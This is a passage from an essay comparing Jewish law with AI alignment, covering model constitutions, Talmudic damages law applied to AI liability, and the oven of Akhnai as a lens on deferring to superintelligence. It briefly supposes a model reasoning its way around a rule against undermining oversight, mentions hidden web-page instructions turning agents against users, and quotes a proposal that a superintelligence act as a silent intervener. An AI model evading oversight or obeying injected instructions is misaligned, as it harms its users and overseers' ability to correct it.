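Better training material might help. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) proposes that law should be a "coach" for AI as well as an umpire. Statutes and court decisions contain a huge number of worked examples, and the analogies that courts have rejected could teach a model how far a rule extends. Boeglin imagines asking ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, when a room costs $1,000. Agency law would require it to consider what the user wants the room for and not to favour a hotel that pays its developer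 a higher commission, and criminal law would forbid it to blackmail the hotelier for a discount.

Boeglin argues that lawyers mostly agree about what is legal, citing the fact that US appeals courts affirm over 90% of the district court decisions they review. That figure overstates the agreement, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on many points and often uphold decisions they might not have made themselves. Boeglin is more persuasive in answering the objection that law was made for human beings. A ban on conflicts of interest can still serve a purpose for software with no interests of its own, because its developer has interests and could build them into the system where auditors would struggle to find them.

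*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this young field. Developers could train models to obey the law, teach them how lawyers interpret rules, or borrow legal arrangements such as an employee's duties to an employer. The proposal about interpretation is closest to Talmudic study. Suppose a model has instructions to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to unmask anonymous accounts using public information. Kolt and colleagues would have the model look at similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose. They treat obedience to the law as a minimum, since a legal act can still be wrong.

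A few experiments have tried parts of this, with encouraging results. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang gave decision-makers past judgments on similar cases to consult. Across two tasks, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for people and by more than twenty for a language model. In a 2025 study, Luxi He and colleagues used 5,000 scenarios drawn from chatbot conversations to test two legal remedies for vague principles. Rewriting the unclear principles made interpreters agree more often, and so did giving them instructions on how to read the text. But interpreters can agree and still be wrong, just as three judges could all wrongly take the midpoint for the estate of 150.

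In 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed building collections of cases deliberately. Experts would name the facts that matter in a field, a language model would vary those facts to produce new cases, and members of the public would judge them. The rabbis did something similar when they asked whether the ruling on the garment would change if the claimants had bought it instead of finding it. Varied cases are useful because they can reveal differences between rules that give the same answers in familiar cases.

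However, a collection of cases is useless to someone who can't find the right one. Koppel, whose lab DICTA builds AI tools for Jewish texts, gives the example of a user who asks about making instant oatmeal on the Sabbath. The relevant rulings are about kneading and may never mention oatmeal. Before it can search, the system has to work out the legal principle, which is a large part of the reasoning.

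### Is halakha like a model constitution?

Hoze describes both halakha and Constitutional AI as "fixed principles with flexible application". The comparison is accurate up to a point, and has become more so. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's original constitution contained conflicting values and gave little guidance on how to reconcile them, a gap Anthropic tried to fill in the revised version. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Both companies' documents have become longer and more detailed.

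But the principles in a model constitution aren't fixed in the way Hoze means. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 document, which had borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, with a very different one. A traditional rabbi could not replace the Torah. The company's freedom to start over is useful if the first draft was bad, but it also means the principles last only as long as the company intends to keep them.

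Jewish law and a model's constitution differ even more in how they are applied. Other rabbis can challenge the reasoning in a responsum, and later decisions draw on it. A model applies its constitution in millions of private conversations, most of which nobody reviews. A developer could get closer to the rabbinic practice by publishing its hardest cases, explaining each decision, and inviting outsiders to dispute the reasoning.

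Hoze also treats flexibility as harmless as long as the principles stay fixed, but the history of the *prosbul* suggests otherwise. The Torah cancels debts every seventh year and warns lenders not to refuse the poor as that year approaches. Mishnah Sheviit 10:3 reports that people were refusing anyway, so Hillel introduced a document that placed a lender's debts in the hands of a court, which could still collect them. The commandment remained in force but lost most of its practical effect. Hillel had good reasons, and the poor could borrow again. But no developer wants a model to find a similar way around the rule against undermining human oversight. If a model is going to interpret its own principles, someone has to decide which of them it may not interpret away. Hillel was a leading authority who acted in public, while a model reasoning its way around a safeguard in the middle of a task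 would have no such authority and would not be acting in public.

### Can halakha keep up?

Koppel believes halakha is well suited to new technology because it changes through many small decisions on particular cases. His main example is a 2013 ruling by Rabbi Asher Weiss, a respected living authority, on electrical devices. Jewish law forbids turning on a light on the Sabbath. Inventors have designed indirect switches, in which a touch only removes an obstacle and another mechanism then lights the lamp.

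Weiss compared the switch with two Talmudic cases of indirect action. Winnowing is forbidden, although the person only throws the grain into the air and the wind blows away the chaff. But people may put containers of water in the path of a fire, so that the heat bursts them and the water puts out the fire. Some early commentators explained the difference by saying that winnowing is indirect by nature, whereas people usually put out fires directly. Others said that the wind works immediately and inevitably, whereas the containers may burst later or not at all.

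Either explanation fits both old cases, but they seem to lead to opposite rulings on the switch. People usually turn on lights directly, so under the commentators' first theory an indirect switch looks permissible. Under the theory about timing and certainty, it is forbidden because the light is sure to come on at once. Weiss forbade it on those grounds and said that adding a slight delay or a little uncertainty would not make it permissible. He was more lenient about walking past street sensors, whose effects are indirect and unintended.

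According to Koppel, Weiss argued in technical terms but knew that the Sabbath restrictions would become meaningless if rabbis allowed every trick switch, and that observant Jews could hardly leave home if rabbis forbade triggering any sensor. His sense of the Sabbath's purpose helped him choose between rules that the precedents supported equally well.

Chaim Saiman, an American scholar of Jewish law, doubts that this success will carry over to other subjects. In *Keeping Kosher in the Age of AI* (2024), a reply to Koppel in Mosaic, he argues that law which develops case by case needs slow change, time for the community to adjust and broad agreement on goals. The Sabbath has had all three. Rabbis have argued for most of a century about which Talmudic category covers electricity. They haven't settled the question, but this has done little harm because observant Jews agree that electricity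 doesn't belong on the Sabbath.

Rabbis don't agree on what the kosher laws are for. Some of these laws concern ingredients, while others discourage Jews from socialising with non-Jews over meals. Lab-grown meat, which AI may help to develop, will force rabbis to choose between these purposes. One Talmudic principle gives a product the status of the creature it comes from, which would rule out lab-grown pork. But Saiman asks whether "beef" grown from DNA in cow's milk would count as dairy, and what to do if a laboratory synthesised the DNA. The Orthodox Union, a large American certifier, has refused to certify a plant-based "Impossible Pork", though it still certifies imitation bacon bits. Saiman expects that rabbis in Israel might welcome food that all Israeli Jews could share, that American rabbis might fear losing a boundary that holds their communities together, and that this disagreement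 could cause a schism.

In his reply, *Will Jewish Tradition Adapt to AI* (Mosaic, 2024), Koppel compares how halakha develops to evolution. Rabbis propose different rulings, communities adopt different practices, and the best-adapted ones survive. He concedes to Saiman that the Sabbath laws may be an exception, because people's intuitions about them are unusually clear. He also warns against simply asking a computer for rulings, because people develop the judgment to handle new cases by studying the arguments behind old decisions.

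Evolution needs time and communities that can try different things and survive their mistakes. AI companies release new models every few months, sometimes to hundreds of millions of people at once, so there may be no separate community left to show how another rule would have worked. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary law has this "pacing problem" too. Koppel sets aside the danger of an AI that destroys humanity, which he thinks gets too much attention, but no tradition could learn from that kind of mistake.

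David Zvi Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology, thinks rabbis have often been slow to respond to new technology because they asked narrow questions. His 2023 essay in *Sapir*, "Judaism at the Speed of Technological Change", contrasts two inventions that spread across Europe in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Rabbis took up the printing press within decades, since it changed how they taught, but wrote little about firearms. One of the first rabbis to mention the Zeppelin asked whether a *sukkah* could stand beneath it. Kalman wants a Jewish think tank that works as fast as technology companies. Yet he writes that public morality "can't be sped up", because it grows out of people's experience, which a think tank can't supply.

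*Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI*, Kalman's (2024) reply to Koppel, raises a problem that speed wouldn't solve. Rabbis answer the questions that people bring them, and the governments and executives who make the largest decisions about AI don't usually ask. Kalman predicts that rabbis will rule on whether a family may feed a dead parent's writings into a chatbot so that the grandchildren can "speak" to it. They are less likely to ask whether companies should sell such a product at all. Kalman therefore wants Jewish leaders to work out basic moral attitudes first and derive rules from them later. Koppel objects that principles not derived from established rules tend to be "generic bromides" that anyone could have written.

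Koppel has a point about bromides, but his method depends on somebody bringing the case. Secular courts have the same limitation, since a judge can award compensation to someone injured by a product but rarely gets to decide whether the product should have existed. A government that relied on case reasoning for AI would still need another institution to ask that question before a product is released.

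## Who pays when an autonomous system does harm?

Case reasoning about compensation for harm done by AI can draw on many old cases. Tractate Bava Kamma covers damage, injury and theft, and many of its cases involve things that do harm without anyone directing them, such as animals that break loose and fires that spread. The rabbis had to decide when the person responsible must pay, and some writers now propose these rulings as models for AI.

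### The ox, the pit and the fire

Mishnah Bava Kamma 1:1 lists four main sources of damage: the ox, the pit, the *maveh* and fire. *Maveh* is an obscure word that may mean an animal that eats someone's crops or a person who does damage. The Mishnah then explains, as translated in Sefaria's *Seder Nezikin*, why a judge can't simply derive the law of one source from another. An ox is alive, unlike a fire, and both can move, unlike a pit. But all four tend to do damage, and someone has a duty to guard them. The next paragraph adds that a person who had to guard something counts as having brought about the damage it does.

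An AI system fits that general rule easily, since somebody decides to run it and could restrain it. It is harder to say which of the four it resembles, and the answer matters because each has its own exemptions.

| Source of damage | How the harm happens | What the person responsible need not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ox that gores | It acts out of character | Half the loss, if it has no record |
| Ox that eats or tramples | It acts as oxen normally do | Damage in a public street |
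| Pit | The victim comes to it | Broken utensils |
| Fire | The wind carries it | Unexpected goods hidden in a haystack |

Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a teaching sheet, suggests dividing a class into groups that treat AI as a pit, an ox or a fire. It describes the ox as somewhat unpredictable and the fire as utterly unpredictable, and compares an unsafe model or dataset to a pit that others might fall into. The pit is a good comparison for a flawed dataset that its makers leave online for anyone to use. But the rabbis didn't think fire was utterly unpredictable. In Posen Library's *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, they argue about how far a fire can spread from someone's land before he stops being liable. Rabbi Eliezer says sixteen cubits (about eight metres), Rabbi Akiva says fifty, and Rabbi Simeon says it depends on the fire.

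Maimonides followed Rabbi Simeon. The EU's AI Act uses a fixed number, like Rabbi Akiva's, when it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act also lets the European Commission designate models on other grounds, including what they can do, an approach Rabbi Simeon would presumably prefer.

### An ox with a record

Oxen routinely eat and trample things, so their owner pays in full from the first occasion, at least when it happens on the victim's land. Oxen don't normally gore, so if one with no record of goring does, its owner pays half the loss, and the victim can collect only from the value of that ox. Once an ox has gored three times, with a warning to its owner each time, it is "forewarned", and its owner pays in full for any further goring, out of his best property.

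Suppose an ox worth 100 kills an ox worth 400, ignoring what the carcass is worth. Half the loss is 200, but the goring ox is worth only 100, so its owner owes 100 if it has no record. If it is forewarned, he owes 400. (These figures assume two Jewish owners, since the Mishnah has an unequal rule for a gentile's ox.)

The lower payment gives the owner little reason to be careful. If a fence costs 150 and would certainly have prevented the goring, he saves 50 by not building it, but the two owners together end up 250 worse off. An AI company whose liability was capped at the value of one product would also have little reason to be careful, and its first accident might do much more harm than the death of an ox.

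The Mishnah treats wolves, lions, bears, leopards and snakes as forewarned from the start, without requiring three incidents, although one rabbi makes an exception for tame ones other than snakes. English and American judges developed similar rules. The keeper of a wild animal paid for any harm it did, but a dog's owner usually paid only if he already knew the dog was dangerous. Many US states have since passed laws that make owners pay for the first bite. A regulator could likewise treat a model with strong hacking skills as dangerous even if it has no record of harm.

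For other systems, someone would have to decide what a record covers. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 37*, an ox is forewarned only for Sabbaths, so its owner pays in full for damage it does on a Sabbath and half for damage on a weekday. Rav Zevid and Rav Pappa disagree about whether an ox that gores other oxen should also be presumed dangerous to other species. Their dispute depends on whether the Mishnah contains the word "and". If an AI agent has deleted users' files three times, a register of incidents would need to show what it deleted and under what conditions, or nobody could tell what its owner had been warned about.

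The rabbis also disagreed about precautions. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 9*, an owner ties up his ox or locks the gate properly, but the ox gets out and does damage. Rabbi Meir makes him pay whether or not the ox was forewarned. Rabbi Judah exempts him if it was. Rabbi Eliezer, in Sefaria's *Bava Kamma.55b.1 20*, says that the only sufficient safeguard for a forewarned ox is a knife, meaning slaughter. An AI company that has already had three serious failures might face the same argument about whether to monitor the model more closely or retire it.

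### Giving a torch to someone who can't judge

In Hoze's analogy of the lit torch, the giver stays liable because the person holding it can't exercise moral judgment, and neither can AI.

The Mishnah behind this claim, Bava Kamma 6:4, begins with the opposite rule. Someone who sends fire with a deaf-mute, a mentally incompetent person or a minor is exempt under human law, though liable under the law of Heaven. If he sends it with a competent adult, the adult pays.

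In the Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 59b*, two rabbis dispute how far the exemption goes. Resh Lakish, quoting Hizkiyya, limits it to cases where the giver hands over a glowing coal and the recipient fans it into a flame. Someone who hands over a lit torch has to pay, because his own act caused the fire. Rabbi Yohanan exempts even the giver of a torch, because the recipient's handling of it did the damage. In his view, the giver has to pay only if he supplied everything needed for a fire, including the wood and the flame. Maimonides later ruled as Resh Lakish had.

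Resh Lakish and Maimonides agree with Hoze about the torch, but his reason is unsound. The person who receives a coal has no more capacity than the person who receives a torch, yet neither rabbi makes the giver of the coal pay. The two cases differ in the object. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Setting a Fire Loose; Fanning a Fire Together with the Wind* explains that a coal goes out if people leave it alone, while a torch is already dangerous. The commentary also offers a reading of Rabbi Yohanan in which even a person without understanding is an independent agent, so his action does come between the giver and the fire.

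As an illustration, releasing a model whose dangerous abilities appear only after somebody retrains it is like handing over a coal, while releasing one already connected to the controls of a power station is like handing over a torch. Under Hoze's argument, the company that released the model would be equally liable in both cases.

Software that acts on its own looks more like an ox than like a child carrying a torch. Under Talmudic law, an owner who leaves his ox with a minor pays for the damage it does, because the ox acts by itself. But a software owner who relied on this comparison could also ask to pay only half the damages the first three times, as an ox's owner does.

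It also matters what the owner told the agent to do. The rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing normally protects the sender, but on Ravina's view it doesn't protect someone who sends an agent who has no legal obligations. Yet a person who sends fire with a minor is exempt. The medieval commentator Ritva explained, in Yeshivat Har Etzion's account, that the sender only put the fire in the minor's hands and never told him to burn anything. This implies that the sender would be liable if he had given that instruction. On that reading, a user who orders an AI agent to crash a competitor's website must pay for the damage. If the user only asked it to win more customers, and it crashed the website without being told to, the user has a better defence.

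### Harm at one remove

The rabbis call remote, indirect damage *grama*, and no human court makes anyone pay for it. *Garmi* is less remote indirect damage, for which people do have to pay. Authorities disagree about how to distinguish the two, but Nevins gives a common test, under which damage must be direct, immediate and certain to count as *garmi*. Jewish Virtual Library quotes Rabbi Joshua's examples of harms that only Heaven punishes, which include breaking the fence around a neighbour's cattle, bending his crops towards a fire and hiring false witnesses.

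Jewish law can forbid a person to cause a harm even when he wouldn't have to pay for it. Under another Mishnah, a person must keep his ladder away from his neighbour's dovecote, in case a mongoose uses it to reach the birds. In Bava Batra 22b, Rav Tovi bar Mattana infers from this that causing indirect damage is forbidden. So the neighbour can object to the ladder before he loses any birds, even if he couldn't recover their value afterwards. This idea is useful for AI because a court might find it easier to stop a risky use than to trace the harm later.

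Hoze relies on a comment by Isserles that people are liable even for indirect harm if it is "frequent and usual", and says bias in automated lending and hiring is both. The idea goes back to medieval commentators who thought the sages penalised common kinds of indirect harm as a deterrent. The argument is a fair answer to a company that blames its algorithm. But a rejected applicant has lost a chance of a job, which is harder to claim for than physical damage such as a burnt haystack.

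The old law is harder to apply when several people share responsibility. Under Mishnah 6:4, if one person brings fire and another brings wood, whoever came second pays. In most AI cases, this rule would make the business that connected the model to its customers liable, not the company that built it. According to the Tosafot, a medieval commentary, one opinion in the Talmud implies that if two people fan a fire that neither could have lit alone, both are exempt, even if they knew that together they would succeed. A harmful AI system might combine one company's data, another's model and a third's software, so under that rule its victims would often get nothing.

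Hoze values the idea of liability before Heaven in cases like these, because a company can obey every regulation and still do harm. The idea is unlikely to deter directors who don't believe in a heavenly court. But a government could copy part of it by finding out who was responsible even when no one can sue. The US National Transportation Safety Board does something similar when it determines the probable cause of a crash, and American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

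### What a guardian owes, and to whom

Hoze also wants liability to rise with the benefit each party receives, and takes this from the law of guardians. *Mishnayos Bava Metzia Perek 7 Mishnah 8* lists four kinds: the unpaid guardian, the borrower, the paid guardian and the renter. If an ox in their care is lost, stolen or hurt, an unpaid guardian can swear that he wasn't at fault and pay nothing. A paid guardian or a renter pays for loss and theft, but not for accidents beyond his control. The borrower, who uses the ox for free, pays for almost everything. Hoze would therefore put the lightest duty on open-source developers who earn nothing, and the heaviest on businesses that profit from free AI tools.

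But these rules settle only what a guardian owes the ox's owner. When the ox gores a stranger's animal, Mishnah Bava Kamma 4:9 puts all four guardians in the owner's place, and they pay for half or all of the damage depending on the ox's record, regardless of how much they were earning. Hoze's scale suits a company that loses data a customer gave it to store, but it doesn't determine what an injured bystander is owed.

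In Bava Kamma 40a, the rabbis do divide a stranger's compensation between two people, because one of them lacked information. A man borrows an ox without knowing that it is forewarned. If it does 400 worth of damage, he and the owner pay 200 each. The rabbis ask why he should pay anything, since he could say that he borrowed an ox and not a lion. They answer that he knew it gored, so he would have expected to pay half anyway. A hospital that licenses an AI system could make a similar claim if the developer had kept quiet about earlier failures.

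### The slave who could ruin his master

An AI system may come to resemble a person more than an ox, and the rabbis had a different rule for slaves. Mishnah Yadayim 4:7 records a dispute over it between the Sadducees and the Pharisees, two Jewish parties of the late Second Temple period. In Posen Library's *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah*, the Sadducees complain that the Pharisees make an owner pay for damage by his ox or donkey but not by his slave. They argue by *kal va-homer* that if an owner must pay for damage by his ox, which he has no duty to make keep the commandments, he should certainly pay for damage by his slave, whose observance is his responsibility.

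The Pharisees reply that a slave, unlike an ox, has understanding. If masters had to pay, a slave angry at his master could burn somebody's grain at the master's expense. In OU Torah's *Bava Kamma*, Rav Ashi says that a slave could cost his master a hundred *maneh* every day, which is fifty times the basic marriage settlement for a first-time bride. The slave became liable only if he was later freed.

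Applied directly to AI, this rule would excuse companies once their systems became clever enough to do serious harm. A freed slave might eventually earn the money to pay, but software owns nothing. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, suggesting in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay.

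Other legal systems addressed the Pharisees' worry while still giving victims some compensation. A Roman master could hand over the slave to the victim instead of paying, so the slave's spite could cost him no more than the slave's value. Modern employers pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but usually not for private revenge.

The worry still applies to AI, even if no AI system ever bears a grudge. People can hide instructions in a web page that cause an AI agent to act against its user. If the user had to pay for all the harm the agent did, anyone who wanted to ruin him could easily do so. That is an argument for putting some of the cost on the developer, who can build defences against such attacks.

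### What the law says now

The Talmud offers little guidance on developers' liability, because the oxen in its cases have no manufacturer. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, faced this gap in an article on self-driving cars, which Nevins summarises. Karelitz had held people liable for machines that they set in motion, such as cars and motorised ploughs. Sprung and Malka reply that a self-driving car is more like a pack animal that finds its own way than an ox yoked to a plough, and that passengers shouldn't pay for failures they couldn't have anticipated. That seems fair to the passengers, but it leaves open who should compensate an injured pedestrian.

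Under EU law, liability falls first on the manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof too difficult, the court may presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. When several companies are liable, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, which avoids the problem of the two people fanning the fire.

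The directive also does not reduce liability for a product's first harmful act, the equivalent of an ox's first goring. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the directive exempts free software developed outside any commercial activity, which is close to what Hoze wants for open-source developers. Unless a member state decides otherwise, manufacturers can also escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

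The directive would not help Hoze's rejected job applicant, because it covers only death, injury, and damage to private property and data. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so these claims still depend on national law and on the rules against discrimination.

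The United States has no general federal statute on who pays for harm by AI. Courts mostly apply state law on negligence and defective products, along with older federal laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Hoze cites, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a claim against the maker of the screening software as an agent of the employers who used it. In August 2025 a Florida jury put 67% of the blame for a fatal crash on a driver who had been reaching for his phone while using Tesla's Autopilot, and 33% on Tesla. The Mishnah's rule about fire and wood would have placed liability on whoever acted last.

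### One model, a million copies

The law of the goring ox assumes one animal with one history. If every copy of an AI model counts as a separate ox, each can do harm three times while its owner pays only half the damages, and a million copies could injure three million people before anyone paid in full. It makes more sense to treat the model as one ox, so that three incidents anywhere put every user on notice and make them liable for full damages. But then the cap on the first payments, which is the value of the ox, is hard to apply, because a single copy costs almost nothing to make while the model as a whole may be worth billions.

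The timing rule doesn't fit AI systems either. Maimonides rules that an ox that gores a hundred times in one day is still not forewarned, because something may have upset it that day. A faulty update can make a model fail thousands of people in an afternoon, and it would be unreasonable to wait for two more days of failures before treating the model as forewarned.

In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in pacemakers. It ruled that if pacemakers of one series may share a dangerous defect, a court can treat each of them as defective without proof that a particular patient's pacemaker has the fault. That approach suits identical copies of an AI model far better than counting an ox's gorings, as the Talmud does.

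The old law can still help with updates, since developers will say that a new version deserves a clean record. In Sefaria's *Bava Kamma.40a.13*, Rabbi Judah says that an ox's record survives a change of keeper, while Rabbi Jacob says that the ox starts afresh. But an ox that gored on Sabbaths cleared its record only after three Sabbaths in a row without goring, and quiet weekdays in between didn't count. A regulator could likewise require an updated model to pass repeated tests under the conditions in which the old one failed.

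## What do the texts say about deferring to a superior intelligence?

The laws about oxen and fires assume that the owner understands the danger better than anyone. If AI systems come to know more than their supervisors, the supervisors will have to decide whether to follow a system's advice, even when they expect it to be right. Some writers on AI look for an answer in Bava Metzia 59b, where rabbis overrule God.

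### The oven of Akhnai

The rabbis are arguing about an earthenware oven that someone has cut into rings and put back together with sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer thinks it is no longer a complete vessel, so it can't become ritually impure. His colleagues think it still works as an oven, so it can. (*Akhnai* means a snake. The Talmud explains that the rabbis wound their arguments around the oven like one.)

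In the Posen Library's translation, *Oven of Akhnai*, Rabbi Eliezer gives every argument he can and persuades nobody. He says a carob tree will prove him right, and it moves a hundred cubits (about fifty metres). His colleagues reply that a carob tree is no proof in a legal argument. A stream then flows backwards, and the walls of the study hall begin to fall. Rabbi Joshua scolds the walls for interfering in a dispute between scholars. They stop falling, out of respect for him, but stay tilted, out of respect for Rabbi Eliezer.

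Finally Rabbi Eliezer appeals to heaven, and a voice asks why the others are arguing with him when the law always agrees with him. Rabbi Joshua stands and quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." A later scholar, Rabbi Jeremiah, explains that God already gave the Torah at Sinai, so the rabbis ignore heavenly voices and follow the majority, as the Torah tells them to. Years afterwards Rabbi Nathan meets the prophet Elijah and asks what God did at that moment. Elijah says that God smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

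In Deuteronomy, Moses tells the people that the commandments are not too remote for them to keep. Abraham thinks the rabbis' use of the verse fits this meaning, since Moses is telling people not to wait for answers from far away. The use of Exodus 23:2, the verse about the majority, is harder to defend, because the verse warns against following a majority to do wrong and Rabbi Jeremiah quotes only its last few words.

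Retellings often stop at God's smile, but in the Talmud the rabbis go on to burn everything Rabbi Eliezer had declared pure, and they ban him. His student Rabbi Akiva offers to break the news, in case a tactless messenger provokes him into destroying the world. Rabbi Eliezer weeps, and a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley are ruined. A wave nearly drowns Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the rabbis, who protests that he acted "so that disputes will not proliferate in Israel". The sea calms. Imma Shalom, who is Rabbi Eliezer's wife and Gamaliel's sister, still fears what will happen if her husband pours out his grief in prayer. She stops him from doing so until one day she miscounts the month or, in another version, goes to the door to feed a beggar. She finds him praying, and then they hear that her brother has died.

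The Talmud tells this story during a discussion of hurting people with words. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* quotes the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, who thinks God accepts majority rule but not as an excuse for causing pain. In the Jerusalem Talmud's version, which the Center for Modern Torah Leadership translates, Rabbi Eliezer knew that the majority decides and was upset only because his colleagues burned the things in front of him.

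The ban also deprived the rabbis of Rabbi Eliezer's knowledge. Linzer (2010) describes the account of his death, in tractate Sanhedrin, as the companion to the oven story. His colleagues come to see him but still sit four cubits away. He tells them that he knows three hundred laws about one kind of skin disease and nobody ever asked him about them. Rabbi Joshua declares the ban over only after Rabbi Eliezer dies. The rabbis could have overruled him about the oven and kept asking him questions, and people could treat an AI adviser the same way.

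### Samuel's argument, and two replies

*The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*, a December 2025 Vox article by the journalist Sigal Samuel, compares the heavenly voice to a superintelligence. Samuel supposes that alignment researchers succeed completely and build a machine that is both all-knowing and good. Samuel doubts that people should let even this machine make their major decisions, because people find meaning partly through making choices, and a machine that always chose well for them could take that away. The article also cites John Hick, a philosopher of religion who argued that God keeps some distance so that people can develop their own character.

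Samuel put the story to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who did some of the founding work on modern AI. They share their first names with the two rabbis (Yoshua is a form of Joshua), and each agreed with his namesake. Bengio said that even a god-like intelligence "should not be the one deciding for us what we want". In his view, human values come from emotion and empathy as well as reason, so they are not an external truth that a cleverer mind could discover.

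Yudkowsky remembered the story from his Orthodox upbringing. He thinks nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence, but that people should build one once they know how, because they will need it to settle other solar systems before the sun dies. He wants it to follow what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, which means working out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, and then acting on that. He told Samuel he was broadly content for such a machine to decide whether to drop a bomb, if 80% of humanity would be 80% coherent about wanting it. He added that perhaps the machine should act as "the silent divine intervention", so that nobody has to choose whether to obey it.

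The rabbis in the story counted the opinions they actually held, whereas Yudkowsky's machine would count the opinions people would hold if they were better informed. If the heavenly voice was telling the truth, better-informed rabbis would have agreed with Rabbi Eliezer, and the machine would have ruled in his favour.

Samuel objects that a machine of this kind could impose the majority's wishes on minorities everywhere, with no way to escape. The worry is fair, and the oven story is an awkward response to it because the majority in that story bans a lone dissenter who, according to God, was right.

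### Choices that have no best answer

Samuel also draws on Ruth Chang, an Oxford philosopher who thinks machines should leave some decisions to people because no option is best. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) discusses the choice between a career in law and one in philosophy. Each is better in some respects, and neither seems better overall. Chang argues that this does not make them equally good.

The legal career is certainly better with a slightly higher salary. If the legal and philosophical careers were equally good, the better-paid legal career would have to be better than the philosophical one. But many people who can't choose between the two careers still can't choose when the legal salary goes up a little. For them, the original legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one, nor equally good. Chang says such options are "on a par".

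When options are on a par, a person's existing reasons don't decide between them. Ruth Chang thinks people can then create a new reason by committing to something, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and that these commitments help make them who they are. A machine can't make these commitments for them. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares a machine that settles such questions to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career and spouse. The parents' choices may be good, but the child becomes the person they had in mind.

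Samuel's summary departs from Chang's view on one point. Samuel writes that a woman torn between becoming a nun and becoming a mother cannot compare the two because no single yardstick measures both. Chang replies to this kind of argument that people often compare things without a common unit. For example, a lifetime achievement contributes more to a person's life than apple pie does, even though nobody has a unit for both.

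Software often ranks options by giving each a score, and any two scores are either equal or one is higher. Suppose a hiring system rates Ana 8 for experience and 5 for originality, and rates Ben 5 for experience and 8 for originality. The last column shows Ana's total if her experience rating rises to 8.2.

| Weight given to experience | Ana | Ben | Ana with slightly more experience |
|---|---|---|---|
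| 40% | 6.20 | 6.80 | 6.28 |
| 50% | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| 60% | 6.80 | 6.20 | 6.92 |

A system that uses only the 50% weight rates the candidates equal, then picks Ana as soon as she gains a little experience. A system that accepts any weight from 40% to 60% finds that neither candidate leads at every weight, before or after Ana gains that experience, and can refer the choice to a person. Chang would probably regard this as an approximation. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes hard choices from cases of uncertainty or vague standards, where tossing a coin would be acceptable. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang's team set out to build simple systems that recognise hard choices and ask people to resolve them. Recruitment was one of the project's main examples.

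Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, much as people do. But a system can weigh many considerations and still reduce them to a single score. Downes also asks which human values AI should respect. Chang's method doesn't answer that question, because somebody has to decide which considerations count before a machine can determine that two options are on a par.

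Many of the most important moral choices may be hard in Chang's sense, and a machine that recognised them as hard would have little to say about them. When Samuel raised this, Chang agreed: "Probably we are creating an AI that will systematically fall silent." She added that people should want this.

Chang and Rabbi Joshua defend human decisions for different reasons. Chang argues that in a hard choice, a superintelligence has no better answer to offer. Her argument allows people to accept a machine's judgment whenever one option is better, and she expects machines to make many decisions of that kind. The question about the oven did have a correct answer, and the heavenly voice gave it, so Rabbi Joshua was defending the more difficult position that people may reject an answer even when it is correct.

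### Did the majority get it right?

Some commentators avoided that position by denying that the voice was correct. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Authority, Heavenly Voices and the Interpretation of Torah* explains that, according to the Tosafot, a medieval commentary, the voice came to protect Rabbi Eliezer's honour and did not give God's real view of the case. If so, the rabbis never rejected a superior answer, and the story offers little guidance on AI. Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Spanish scholar, held that Rabbi Eliezer was right, but that the majority's mistaken ruling stood because God had left the law to human effort and intelligence.

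Rabbi Joshua's refusal to heed heavenly voices conflicts with Eruvin 13b, where a heavenly voice decided in favour of Hillel's school. The rabbis of the Talmud noticed this themselves. In a passage on Sefaria, they say that for Rabbi Joshua, the dispute between Hillel's school and Shammai's is still undecided. Since the law does follow Hillel's school, later scholars looked for a difference between this heavenly voice and the one Rabbi Joshua rejected.

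According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, one answer in the Tosafot is that rabbis generally do obey a heavenly voice, and ignored this one only because Rabbi Eliezer had summoned it. Another is that the voice that ruled for Hillel's school upheld an existing majority, resolving doubts about whether the sharper minds in Shammai's school should count for more. Maimonides never lets a heavenly voice decide the law. YUTorah's *Can A Navi Innovate New Laws?* reports that Joseph Karo, in his commentary on Maimonides, asks how Maimonides could then explain the ruling for Hillel, and leaves the question open.

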